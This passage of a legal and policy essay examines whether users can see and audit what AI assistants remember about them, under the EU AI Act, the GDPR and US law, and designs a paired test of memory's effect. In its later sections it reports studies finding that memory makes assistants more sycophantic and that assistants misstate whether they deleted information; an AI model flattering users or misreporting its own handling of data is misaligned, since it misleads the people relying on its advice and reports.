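It is less clear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, takes effect. It is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it formally applies from 2 August 2026. A consumer manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives the same date, but it predates the Omnibus. However, the right covers only decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that makes a listed system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Before then,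 a rejected job applicant could argue that Annex III is enough to identify the systems concerned, and the employer could reply that no system in a listed use is legally high-risk yet. The employer's reading seems more natural, but the Omnibus does not settle the point.

If a high-risk system is on the market before the new date, the high-risk requirements apply to its provider and deployers only if its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that this exception covers further copies of the same model, so a company can keep selling an unchanged hiring tool after December 2027 without meeting those requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exception does not affect the Article 50 notice.

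### What Ana receives, and what a job applicant receives

Suppose Ana lives in the EU. Under Article 50, her assistant has to make clear that it is an AI system, but she has known this for eight months. She may also be entitled to reminders. The Commission's example is AI companions, and Ana uses a general-purpose assistant, but her nightly conversations about her day fit the description of long-running exchanges in a sensitive setting. The notice need not mention that the assistant has saved 40 entries, that she asked for only two of them, or that one is about her fear of failure.

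Article 13 does not entitle the user to any information, because her assistant is not high-risk. Even if it were, the instructions for use would go to deployers, and the Act does not count someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes as a deployer.

Ana also receives nothing under Article 26(11) or Article 86, which both concern decisions about people that involve high-risk systems. When the assistant advised her in March to stay in her job, the company made no decision about her. She made the decision herself, perhaps influenced by an old saved entry. Even if Annex III listed assistants, the right to an explanation in Article 86 would not cover this advice, because it applies only to a decision "taken by the deployer" that has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

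Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has breached the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale follow the rules. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page, the authority must take such complaints into account in its surveillance work. The article does not entitle complainants to a remedy or an answer to their questions. Ana could report a missing AI notice, but an unfair saved entry breaches none of the transparency duties described here.

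If Ana's assistant runs on a general-purpose model made by the same company, as ChatGPT does, the AI Office would handle the complaint. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works, and can inspect the company's premises and records. It must publish the main content of any decision that finds a breach. Officials investigating a possible breach could therefore examine the memory system in far more detail than Ana can, but these powers do not require them to show her what it holds about her.

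In another invented example, Tomas applies for a job as a warehouse manager. The employer uses an AI system to rank 200 applicants by their CVs and test results, and a recruiter reads only the top 20. Ranking applicants is a listed use, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. This system profiles applicants because it evaluates personal aspects of each one. The provider therefore cannot claim an exemption by arguing that the system merely prepares for the recruiter's assessment, although that is one of the four conditions for an exemption.

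If the rules for listed uses apply to this system in full, Tomas is much better informed than Ana, because the employer has to tell him that it is using a high-risk system. Article 26(11), as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, covers systems that assist in decisions as well as those that make them, so the duty applies even though a recruiter is involved. Before using a system on existing staff, the employer would also have to inform them and their representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

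The employer receives the provider's instructions for use. Tomas has no right to them under Article 13, although they may protect him indirectly. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that deployers can use them in the impact assessments that data protection law requires.

Tomas can ask for an explanation if the employer rejects him and he believes the decision harmed his health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must then give him "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

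How much he would learn is uncertain. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a generous reading. It recommends that an explanation include the personal data the system used, how it used them and how it reached the result, in enough detail for someone to recognise a breach and complain under Article 85. It also recommends that employers and other deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and promptly give reasons if they refuse one. The Act's words "main elements of the decision" could support an explanation of this kind, but they could also support a short paragraph about qualifications and test scores.

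On BEUC's reading, Tomas would get much of what a user-facing audit should provide, but only for this one decision. He would learn which information the system used and how it affected the outcome. Ana wants to know the same about her entry. The Act treats them differently because of what each system is used for, not how much personal information it holds. The employer's system may hold two pages about Tomas, while Ana's assistant has a record of about 240 evenings.

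This is sensible because Tomas could lose his livelihood if he is rejected, and the rejection gives him a specific event to ask about and an employer who can answer for it. Most uses of an assistant have much smaller consequences, and a legal duty to explain every reply would be unreasonable. But an approach based on decisions is badly suited to influence that builds up over many conversations, because there may be no single decision for the user to challenge.

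### Should data protection law do this instead?

Defenders of the Act can say that critics like Brcic are blaming a product safety law for not being a data protection law. The GDPR already gave people rights over the data companies hold about them, including a right of access, and a second right of access in the AI Act might only cause confusion about which one applies.

The texts support this as an account of what lawmakers intended. Article 2(7), as amended by the Omnibus, provides that data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act and that, apart from two specific articles, the Act does not affect the GDPR. The European Commission's guidelines explain that the Article 50 notice serves a different purpose from the information companies owe people under data protection law and does not replace it. Authorities enforce Article 50 through the EU's system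 for checking products. The Act's preamble states that other EU and national laws already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems (European Commission, *Recital 170*).

Article 86 also gives a right to an explanation only where EU law does not already provide one. BEUC concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. In a scholarly opinion, AlgoSoc similarly argues that the limits on Article 86 may make it less significant than its GDPR equivalent.

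Yet Article 86 also weakens the defence. The Act's stated aims include protecting fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and lawmakers gave individuals a new right to information alongside the GDPR when they thought it necessary. BEUC had campaigned for that right. The boundary with data protection law is not fixed either. In the Omnibus, lawmakers extended an exception that lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, and it now covers more than the providers of high-risk systems. They could have written a rule on assistants' memory too, and the Act's status as product safety law does not explain why they didn't.

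The defence is strongest on access. Whether Ana can see the saved entry about her fear of failure is a question about personal data, so data protection law is a reasonable place to deal with it. Brcic is right that the AI Act gives her no way to inspect the memory stored about her, but this omission would matter much less if her data protection rights let her see both the entry and the profile behind it.

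It works less well for showing how the entry affected the answers. A complete copy of Ana's data would not show whether the assistant would have advised her differently in March without the entry. To find out, she would need a function in the product that compares replies with and without it. Product law is a natural place to require such a function. Article 50 already requires providers to build a notice into their systems, and lawmakers could have required a comparison tool in the same way.

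## Rights to see, correct and move a stored profile

If the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, already lets people examine an assistant's memory, the audit gap exists only when each law is read separately. Whether it does depends on what Ana wants to know, because the GDPR treats different requests differently. She might ask for the saved entry about her fear of failure, the traits the system has inferred about her, a record of when the assistant used the entry, or an account of how the entry affected the career advice she received in March.

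| GDPR article | Saved entry | Inferred trait | Record of use | Effect on an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14: information | General description | General description | No | General description at most |
| 15: access | Yes | Yes | Probably, if a record exists | Only for certain automated decisions |
| 16: correction | If inaccurate or incomplete | The same, but harder to prove | If inaccurate | No |
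| 17: erasure | Usually | Usually | Usually | Only on later answers |
| 20: portability | If Ana supplied it, otherwise unclear | Probably not | Unclear | No |
| 21: objection | Can stop its use in some cases | Can stop its use in some cases | No | Only on later answers |
| 22: automated decisions | Only if it feeds a decision with serious effects | Only if it feeds such a decision | No | Human review of such a decision |

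### Seeing what the company holds

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a company to tell people why it uses their data, on what legal basis and for how long, whether it collects the data from them (Article 13) or gets it elsewhere (Article 14). Companies usually meet both duties by giving every user the same privacy notice. Ana could learn from the notice that her assistant builds profiles, but not what her own profile contains.

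She needs Article 15 for that. If she asks, the company must confirm whether it is processing her data and give her a copy, normally free of charge and within a month. The copy should include her 40 saved entries and her past conversations.

Ana's right to learn where an entry came from is less certain. Article 15 requires a company to give any available information about the source of data only if it did not collect the data from the person. Ana typed everything herself, so the company could answer that she was the source. She could argue that the company did not collect an inference from her, and so has to explain where it came from. Even without an explanation, she could search the dated conversations for the evening that produced the entry.

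The closest precedent for access to a record of use is *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), in which a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data and why. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of those consultations, but not generally to the employees' names. An assistant's software similarly consults stored data when it pastes a saved entry into the model's input, so Ana can reasonably argue that she is entitled to see when this happened. But Article 15 does not oblige the company to start keeping such a record, so she can obtain one only if it already exists.

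### Are the system's opinions Ana's data?

A company might object that an inference is its own opinion, not Ana's data. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected a similar argument in *Nowak*, decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. The examining body refused, saying the script was not personal data (*CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak*). The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, and that in principle he had a right to see them (*Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner*, press release, 2017).

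The Court reasoned that personal data can be subjective, "in the form of opinions or assessments", provided they relate to the person. According to EU Law Analysis (2017), a legal blog, the Court found that the exam answers related to Nowak because they reflected his knowledge and judgement, the examiners collected them to assess him, and their use could affect his interests, for instance by keeping him out of a profession.

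The statement that Ana fears failure fits this reasoning well because it describes her, the system keeps it to tailor replies to her, and it may affect the advice she gets. The EU data protection authorities' joint guidelines on access also cover inferred data, and specifically the results of personalisation.

The company's best counterargument comes from an older case, *YS and Others* (2014), in which the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. The company could use this ruling to withhold a model's intermediate reasoning about a user, but it would have difficulty withholding the conclusion, which closely resembles an examiner's comment.

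### Correcting and deleting

*Nowak* is less helpful on correction. Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data, but the Court said accuracy depends on why someone collected the data. A wrong exam answer is an accurate record of what the candidate knew that day, so the candidate cannot later replace it with the right one. An examiner's comment would be inaccurate if, for example, it recorded the examiner's evaluation incorrectly.

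By analogy, a company could say that Ana's entry accurately records what its system concluded. That argument seems weak because the examiner's comment explained a mark already given, while the assistant goes on using the entry as a fact about Ana. Article 16 also allows her to complete incomplete data, so she could add that she was anxious during one bad week in January. If she disputes the entry's accuracy, Article 18 allows her to ask the company to restrict its use of the entry while it checks.

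Erasure under Article 17 is often simpler because Ana doesn't have to prove that the entry is false. She can ask the company to delete data it no longer needs, or withdraw her consent and ask it to delete data it held only on that basis. The right has exceptions, such as data needed for legal claims. Deleting the entry cannot undo the advice in March, and an assistant that rereads old conversations might reach the same conclusion again unless she deletes the conversations too.

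She may also find it hard to check whether the deletion worked. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that companies test whether their systems delete memories or only suppress them temporarily. It also warns that a chatbot may wrongly describe how it handled a user's request, so the chatbot's claim to have forgotten something is poor evidence that it has.

### Moving a profile to another assistant

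Article 20 of the GDPR lets people get their data in a structured, machine-readable format and have it sent directly to another company where this is technically feasible. It applies when a company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. Its main limit is that it covers only data that the person "has provided" to the company.

The data protection authorities interpret "provided" broadly in their guidelines on portability, to include data a company observes as someone uses a service, such as a search history or fitness tracker readings. They exclude what the company creates by analysing those data, such as a credit score or a user profile. The distinction is meant to help people switch services without giving a competitor the first company's analysis.

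Ana's conversations and the two entries she asked the assistant to save are therefore portable, but an inferred profile probably is not. The status of the other 38 entries is unclear, because the system wrote them without being asked but may have done little more than repeat her words. Dash and colleagues found that most saved entries are unrequested, so this uncertainty affects most of a typical memory.

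The practical loss may be small. Article 15 still entitles Ana to a copy of the profile, which she could paste into another assistant. A new assistant could also draw its own conclusions from her old conversations, which she may prefer if the old profile was unfair.

### Objecting to a profile and challenging a decision

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to processing that a company bases on its "legitimate interests", one of the regulation's legal grounds. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This right does not apply if the company relies on a contract with Ana. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw that consent. When someone objects to direct marketing, including any profiling for that purpose, the company must always stop. An objection could stop the assistant from using the entry about failure, but Ana would learn nothing about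 the entry's past influence.

Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to these decisions also have a stronger right to an explanation under Article 15. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-203/22* (2025) held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision.

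The ruling requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. A formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how much a change in the data would have affected the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must inform the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests, as MLex (2025) reports.

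Ana needs almost exactly this kind of comparison, but she can demand it only if the assistant's advice counts as an automated decision about her under Article 22. She might cite *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), in which the Court treated a credit score as a decision because lenders relied on it so heavily, and she may have relied just as heavily on her assistant. In *SCHUFA*, however, other companies used the score to decide about the customer, whereas Ana made her own choice. If Article 22 applied to all advice that someone follows, it would cover a large part of what assistants write.

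The GDPR therefore addresses much of Brcic's complaint about seeing stored memories, at least for people in the EU who make a request and get a proper reply. It does not let them find out how those memories changed an ordinary answer.

### What Italy fined Replika for

These rights need enforcement, and the best-known case against a personalised chatbot is Italy's fine on Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in February 2023, citing risks to children (Insurance Journal, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* dates the €5 million fine to 10 April 2025.

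The Garante fined Luka on fairly basic grounds. A summary on datepersonale.md, the website of Moldova's data protection authority, lists three failings up to 2 February 2023: Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, its privacy policy was deficient, and it had no age checks although it said minors could not use the service. The Garante found that the age checks Luka later introduced still had flaws. The articles listed in *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, include those on lawfulness and the duty to inform people (Article 13), but not those on access, correction or automated decisions. The Garante also did not fine Luka for making users emotionally dependent. It left the legal basis for processing over the life of the underlying AI system to a separate investigation.

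The Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal. That case likewise focused on transparency, age checks and the legal basis for using personal data. These cases show that a data protection authority can act against a chatbot, but neither case was about whether a user can examine an inferred profile.

The closest evidence comes from taxi apps. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers used the GDPR to seek their data and information about matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims by drivers against Uber and a rival, Ola, and ordered the companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. The drivers had strong reasons to sue because their income depended on these systems, but few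 people would go to court over an entry in a stored profile.

### The proposal to narrow access

The right of access may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus on data law, separate from the Omnibus on AI. Under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, companies can already refuse or charge for requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission's proposal would also let them refuse access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", and would lower the standard of proof for showing that a request is excessive.

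EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that companies could refuse, delay or charge for access by claiming that a request is abusive. A study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported by Turki, applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those of the Uber and Ola drivers. The study concluded that workers could find it harder to get similar results, because an employer could argue that the workers wanted evidence for an employment dispute rather than data protection.

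Companies do face abusive requests. In one case, a man signed up for the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, asked for his data 13 days later and claimed at least €1,000 when the company refused. Brillen Rottler said that he did this systematically. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) that a company may refuse even a first request if it proves that the person made it only to create grounds for compensation. Companies can already use the law against such schemes, so the case for a broader exception is weaker.

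Ana would pass the test in that ruling, because she wants to know what the company is doing with her data and whether it is allowed to. The preamble to the Commission's proposal could cause her more trouble, because it describes "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests as excessive. A user who doesn't know what an assistant has inferred about her can hardly ask for a particular inference, so she has to make a broad request for everything it has concluded.

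The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has taken a more cautious approach. Its June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, would require a company that refuses a request to demonstrate that the person making it had an abusive intention. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission wanted to narrow. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only after that. Members of Parliament have many amendments to consider first, and the privacy group noyb analysed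 over 1,000 of them for its *Ranking*. Ana keeps her current right until the institutions agree on a text.

### California and the rest of the United States

In California, Ana would have similar rights under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to businesses above certain sizes. The Act is more explicit than the GDPR about inferences, because its definition of personal information includes those a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, "psychological trends", attitudes or abilities. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that businesses must disclose these inferences on request even if they generated them internally, though they need not reveal trade secrets. A business normally has 45 days to respond.

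The rights to deletion and portability are narrower because they cover only information the business collected or obtained from the consumer. A company could delete Ana's messages and argue that it may keep its conclusions about her. She could ask it to correct an inaccurate inference, but she could not sue under the Act if it refused, because individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. The attorney general and the state's privacy agency handle other violations. In the EU she could go to court, and could claim compensation if she proved actual damage.

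From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply with California's regulations on automated decisions. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. People will be able to ask how the technology reached a decision about them and, with some exceptions, to opt out. In California, these rules could help Tomas, the applicant for the warehouse job, but not Ana, because an assistant's advice does not grant or deny her anything the rules cover.

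The United States has no general federal privacy law. Roughly twenty states, including California, have their own, and most of these laws let consumers see, correct and delete their data and obtain a portable copy of what they provided. The laws differ in how they treat inferences about the consumer, which Connecticut has expressly included in its right of access since July 2026.

Where no such law applies, Ana depends on the product's settings and the company's promises. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that deceives its users, but she cannot use that power to obtain her profile. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual controls in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Users can turn memory off, inspect and delete stored items, or open a temporary chat that does not feed into later memory. They have to choose the temporary chat at the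 start, so it does not help someone who realises halfway through that they have shared too much.

Xu and colleagues collected 179 cases from 146 US users who had wanted an assistant to forget something. They recruited people with this experience, so the number does not measure how common it is. The cases included emotionally vulnerable moments, which fall outside the usual legal categories of sensitive data. A setting that hides only health or financial details would probably miss the entry about Ana's fear of failure.

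| What Ana wants | In the EU | In California | Elsewhere in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her 40 saved entries | Yes, by request | Yes, by request | By request in states with a general privacy law; otherwise whatever the product shows |
| The inferred profile | Yes, though a company may dispute its extent | Yes, except for trade secrets | By right in some states, such as Connecticut |
| The conversation behind an entry | Often possible to work out from a full copy | Often possible to work out from a full copy | Only if she can get her old conversations |
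| Correction of the entry about failure | Yes, if inaccurate or incomplete | Yes, if inaccurate | In most states with a privacy law; otherwise through settings |
| Deletion | Usually, including inferences | Her messages; inferences are disputable | In states with a privacy law; otherwise through settings |
| A file to take to another assistant | What she provided; probably not inferences | What the company obtained from her | The data she provided, in most states with a privacy law |
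| A record of when the entry was used | Arguably, if the company keeps one | Uncertain | No general right |
| Whether the entry changed the advice in March | No | No | No |

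## What a user-facing audit is, and the case for a right to one

Ana can use the GDPR to get a copy of the saved entry about her fear of failure, but she would need an audit to find out whether it changed the advice she received in March. An audit compares evidence with a stated standard and reaches a finding. The standard could be a law, a company's published policy or a simple rule, such as that every entry should match something the user said. The evidence could be stored entries, old conversations, system logs or answers to test questions. Trust in the finding should depend on the auditor's independence, which means who chose the evidence and whether the company could suppress an unwelcome result.

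In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine the system. They have the best evidence because they can read the database and the logs, but they work for the company, and the NIST framework does not require it to publish what they find. A regulatory audit, such as an inspection by the EU's AI Office, is more independent, but its purpose is to investigate possible breaches of the law, not to answer one user's question about one entry.

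Third-party auditors are outsiders, such as a hired firm or a university team. Some get access to the company's systems, while others must test the product as ordinary customers. In a user-led audit, Ana would examine her own assistant, perhaps with help from software or an adviser. She has no reason to protect the company, and only she can say whether she fears failure or just had a bad evening. But nearly all her evidence would have to come from the company, so a right to a user-facing audit would mostly be a duty on companies to supply it.

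### Why a list of memories is not an audit

A settings page that lists saved entries provides a little of that evidence, but it gives Ana no standard for judging an entry, and the company decides what appears on the page.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested from outside how complete these memory pages are. They invented two users and gave each 83 personal details, using California's legal definition of personal information as a guide. They chose uncommon details that an assistant was unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they mentioned the details in ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They then compared what each product's memory page showed with what the assistant revealed when asked about each detail directly.

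ChatGPT's page showed 40% of the details, but direct questions drew out 71%. For Claude, both figures were 25%. Gemini and Copilot showed none, although direct questions drew out 30% from Gemini and 35% from Copilot. Across the five assistants, the share of details shown in the visible memory was on average 21 percentage points lower than the share drawn out by direct questions. The researchers switched off recall of past conversations for this comparison, so that feature should not explain the gap.

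A test with two invented users can give only rough percentages, and companies change these pages often. The result still matters, because a user could read ChatGPT's page carefully and never discover what it left out. She also could not easily repeat the test. The whole project took Jarin and colleagues about 3,800 sessions and 400 hours of automated conversation.

### Five questions for an audit

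A complete audit of Ana's memory would answer five questions. The table lists the evidence each one needs and what a ChatGPT user can get from the product itself.

| Question | Evidence needed | What the product offers |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system hold? | A full copy of the entries and the inferred profile | A summary and a list of entries, which may be incomplete |
| Where did it come from? | A link from each entry to the conversation behind it | Old conversations that the user can search |
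| When did the system use it? | A log of the stored material that went into each answer | A partial list of sources under some answers |
| How did it change the answer? | Answers to the same question with and without it | A rough comparison, using a temporary chat |
| Did deletion work? | Logs, or test questions after deletion | The assistant's own reply, which is weak evidence |

Companies can build memory that records where its contents came from. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a paper on personalisation, compares four memory systems that developers can add to an assistant. One of them, Zep, links every stored fact to the exchange that produced it, and another, Letta, keeps a history of edits to its memory. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT's original saved memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". But Dash and colleagues could trace each entry to its message using the exported files, so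 the company held the link and did not show it on the memory page.

Since 5 May 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to see some of what a personalised answer drew on. OpenAI introduced this feature, called memory sources, on all its consumer plans that day, according to Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can open the list of sources under an answer and edit or delete entries, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Because the list is incomplete, VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* warns that businesses could end up with two conflicting records of the same answer, the visible sources and their own logs.

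An outside test is most useful for checking deletion. After deleting everything they could, Jarin and colleagues asked about the same details again. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 27% of its answers to direct questions, Copilot in 24%, Replika in 13% and Claude in under 1%. Gemini never did, although it revealed a few details in response to other kinds of prompt. As outsiders, the researchers could not tell where the surviving data were or how long they would remain.

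Asking the assistant what it remembers is a poor substitute for these tests, because a model may agree that a user once told it something when its store has no record of it. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests for excessive personalisation, includes questions about false memories for this reason.

### What researchers found in real memories

Tests with invented users cannot show what a chatbot saves about real people. The study by Dash and colleagues is still the most detailed evidence on this. In it, 96% of the saved entries were made without a detected request from the user, and only 25 of the 80 participants had ever asked ChatGPT to save, change or forget a memory.

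Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share of unrequested entries, 95%, in a larger and very different sample of 7,051 entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also detected requests by keyword, but searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings. Neither figure shows that users objected, and many may have been glad not to repeat themselves.

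The model that Dash and colleagues used to label the entries was much more reliable on psychological information, where its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time, than on personal data. It labelled about half of the entries as psychological. Of these, 73% recorded a desire, such as a goal or a preference, and only 14% recorded an emotion. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data, but the share under the law is probably higher, because after *Nowak* almost any statement about an identifiable user's life would count. A more informative figure is the 7% of entries that contained the sensitive kinds of data the GDPR specially protects, most often about health. At least one such entry appeared for 54% of participants.

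The study's most reassuring headline figure, that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what users had said, is also its least reliable. It is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, which included earlier saved entries, most of them written by the system without being asked. When the researchers compared entries only with the messages that triggered them, the overlap fell to 47%. An entry can also share most of its words with a conversation and still misstate it.

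In their other, more useful check, they asked a model to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and the system saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the 9% were probably sound, because the model could not see files that users had uploaded. At the same rate, three or four of Ana's 40 entries would have little or no support.

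Mistakes about how long something lasts are harder to catch. Dash and colleagues found far more goals and intentions than passing moods, and took this as a sign that the system keeps durable information, as OpenAI intends. Zaman and Hoque, by contrast, describe a question about a current symptom that became an entry about a lasting condition. An entry stating that Ana fears failure looks durable in either case, and only the original conversation could show whether it is based on one evening.

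The health figures are less helpful. Zaman and Hoque report health information in 41% of entries, but most of those entries recorded an age, sex or occupation that the labelling model had connected to health. The same model rated 82% of all entries as carrying no privacy risk. Both studies cover ChatGPT's older saved entries, not its newer background synthesis. That synthesis combines many conversations, so a statement in it may be much harder to trace to a single message.

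### Whether people can use the controls

Users benefit from evidence only if they can find it. Xu and colleagues gave 15 people a sensitive situation to discuss with an assistant, then told them to assume they did not want it remembered. Only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation.

One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then asked for the number to see what would happen. The assistant said it did not remember, but the number was still visible in the conversation, and the participant did not believe the assistant. Deletions need testing, so the participant was right to try, but had no good way to do it.

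The assistant was a prototype that the participants had never used, so people might do better with a familiar product. Still, the problem matches what Xu and colleagues heard in their larger survey. Some people who had deleted something still doubted that it was gone, and others had done nothing because they did not know what would work. Zaman and Hoque found another obstacle when they tried ChatGPT themselves. It did not always show a notice when it had updated its memory.

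### Does memory make assistants more agreeable?

To find out how memory changes answers, an auditor needs something to measure. Researchers have concentrated on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should not. For example, an assistant with the entry about Ana's fear of failure in its input might reassure her about staying in her job when a good adviser would question the decision.

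Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversation histories. Thirty-eight students at US colleges used a study chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers condensed each history into a memory profile. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person asking had done something wrong.

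With a memory profile, the share of sycophantic answers rose by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly in GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. When the three affected models received the full conversations instead of a profile, the increases were only 2 to 12 points. Jain and colleagues had paired each profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. If so, deleting an unfair entry would help Ana less than turning the feature off.

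Later work gives the profile's content a larger role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. A response counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. A different user's profile made little difference, so the presence of a profile cannot by itself explain the effect.

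The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. It shrank when a long stretch of unrelated text came between the profile and the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their study as a stress test, because real memories are sparser and messier than the profiles they used.

The two studies used different questions, criteria and models, so 7 points and 45 points do not contradict each other. Because results vary this much with the setup, and the companies have released newer models since, nobody can look up how much memory sways a particular assistant for a particular user, and someone who wants to know about Ana's assistant has to test it.

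### A paired test

The test compares answers to the same questions with memory on and off. In an invented example, an auditor writes 100 questions of the kind Ana asks. Each contains a plan or belief that a good adviser would challenge, because agreeing with a sound plan is not a fault. The auditor asks the assistant each question once with memory on and once with it off, in a new conversation each time. A judge who does not know whether memory was on marks whether each answer agrees with Ana. The judge finds that 70 of the 100 answers agree with her when memory is on, compared with 50 when it is off.

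The difference is 20 percentage points, but some of it could be chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the auditor treats the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.068$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 13 points, so it runs from about 7 to 33 points. Memory probably makes this assistant more agreeable, but the test cannot distinguish a modest effect from a large one.

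The auditor can often do better by using the fact that the answers come in pairs. Let $b$ be the number of questions on which the assistant agreed only with memory on, $c$ the number on which it agreed only with memory off, and $n$ the number of pairs. The standard error is then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ is 25 and $c$ is 5, the difference is still 20 points, but the interval narrows to about 10 to 30. Some questions tend to get agreement whatever the assistant remembers, and pairing removes that source of variation. If memory has no consistent relation to which questions get agreement, as when $b$ is 35 and $c$ is 15, pairing doesn't narrow the interval, which is again 7 to 33.

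Repeating questions can widen the interval. The auditor might write only 20 questions and ask each one five times in each setting. That still makes 100 pairs, but five answers about the same career plan reveal less about the assistant in general than answers about five different plans. With $m$ repeats of each question, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the on-off differences for the same question, the standard error grows by a factor of

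$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 1.7. The interval of 7 to 33 points then becomes roughly −3 to 43, which includes zero. An auditor who ignored the repeats would report a clear effect that the data do not support. Jain and colleagues faced a similar problem because each student's history produced many answers, so they grouped the errors by participant.

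If Ana cares about a single question, such as whether to leave her job, the auditor should ask it many times with and without the entry about failure, and claim nothing about other topics. *ConMem* (2026) describes a similarly narrow comparison. A model compares an answer produced with a particular memory to one produced without it, determines whether the memory changed the answer, and classifies any change as useful, unnecessary or risky. A useful change must be relevant, supported by the user's history and no broader than that history justifies. These criteria let an auditor evaluate a change as well as detect it, although a single pair of answers could still differ by chance.

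Ana could try a crude version herself, because OpenAI's temporary chats do not use memory. She would have to send 200 messages, and those she sent in ordinary chats might enter her memory and affect later answers. She could not recreate the conditions in March if the model, the entry or the rest of her profile had since changed. The company could solve most of these problems by letting users rerun a question without a chosen entry and by keeping dated versions of the profile.

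### The argument for a right

Companies could offer such tools voluntarily. The argument for requiring them by law has four premises: stored profiles shape answers, users cannot see how, existing rights do not let them find out, and disclosure would help.

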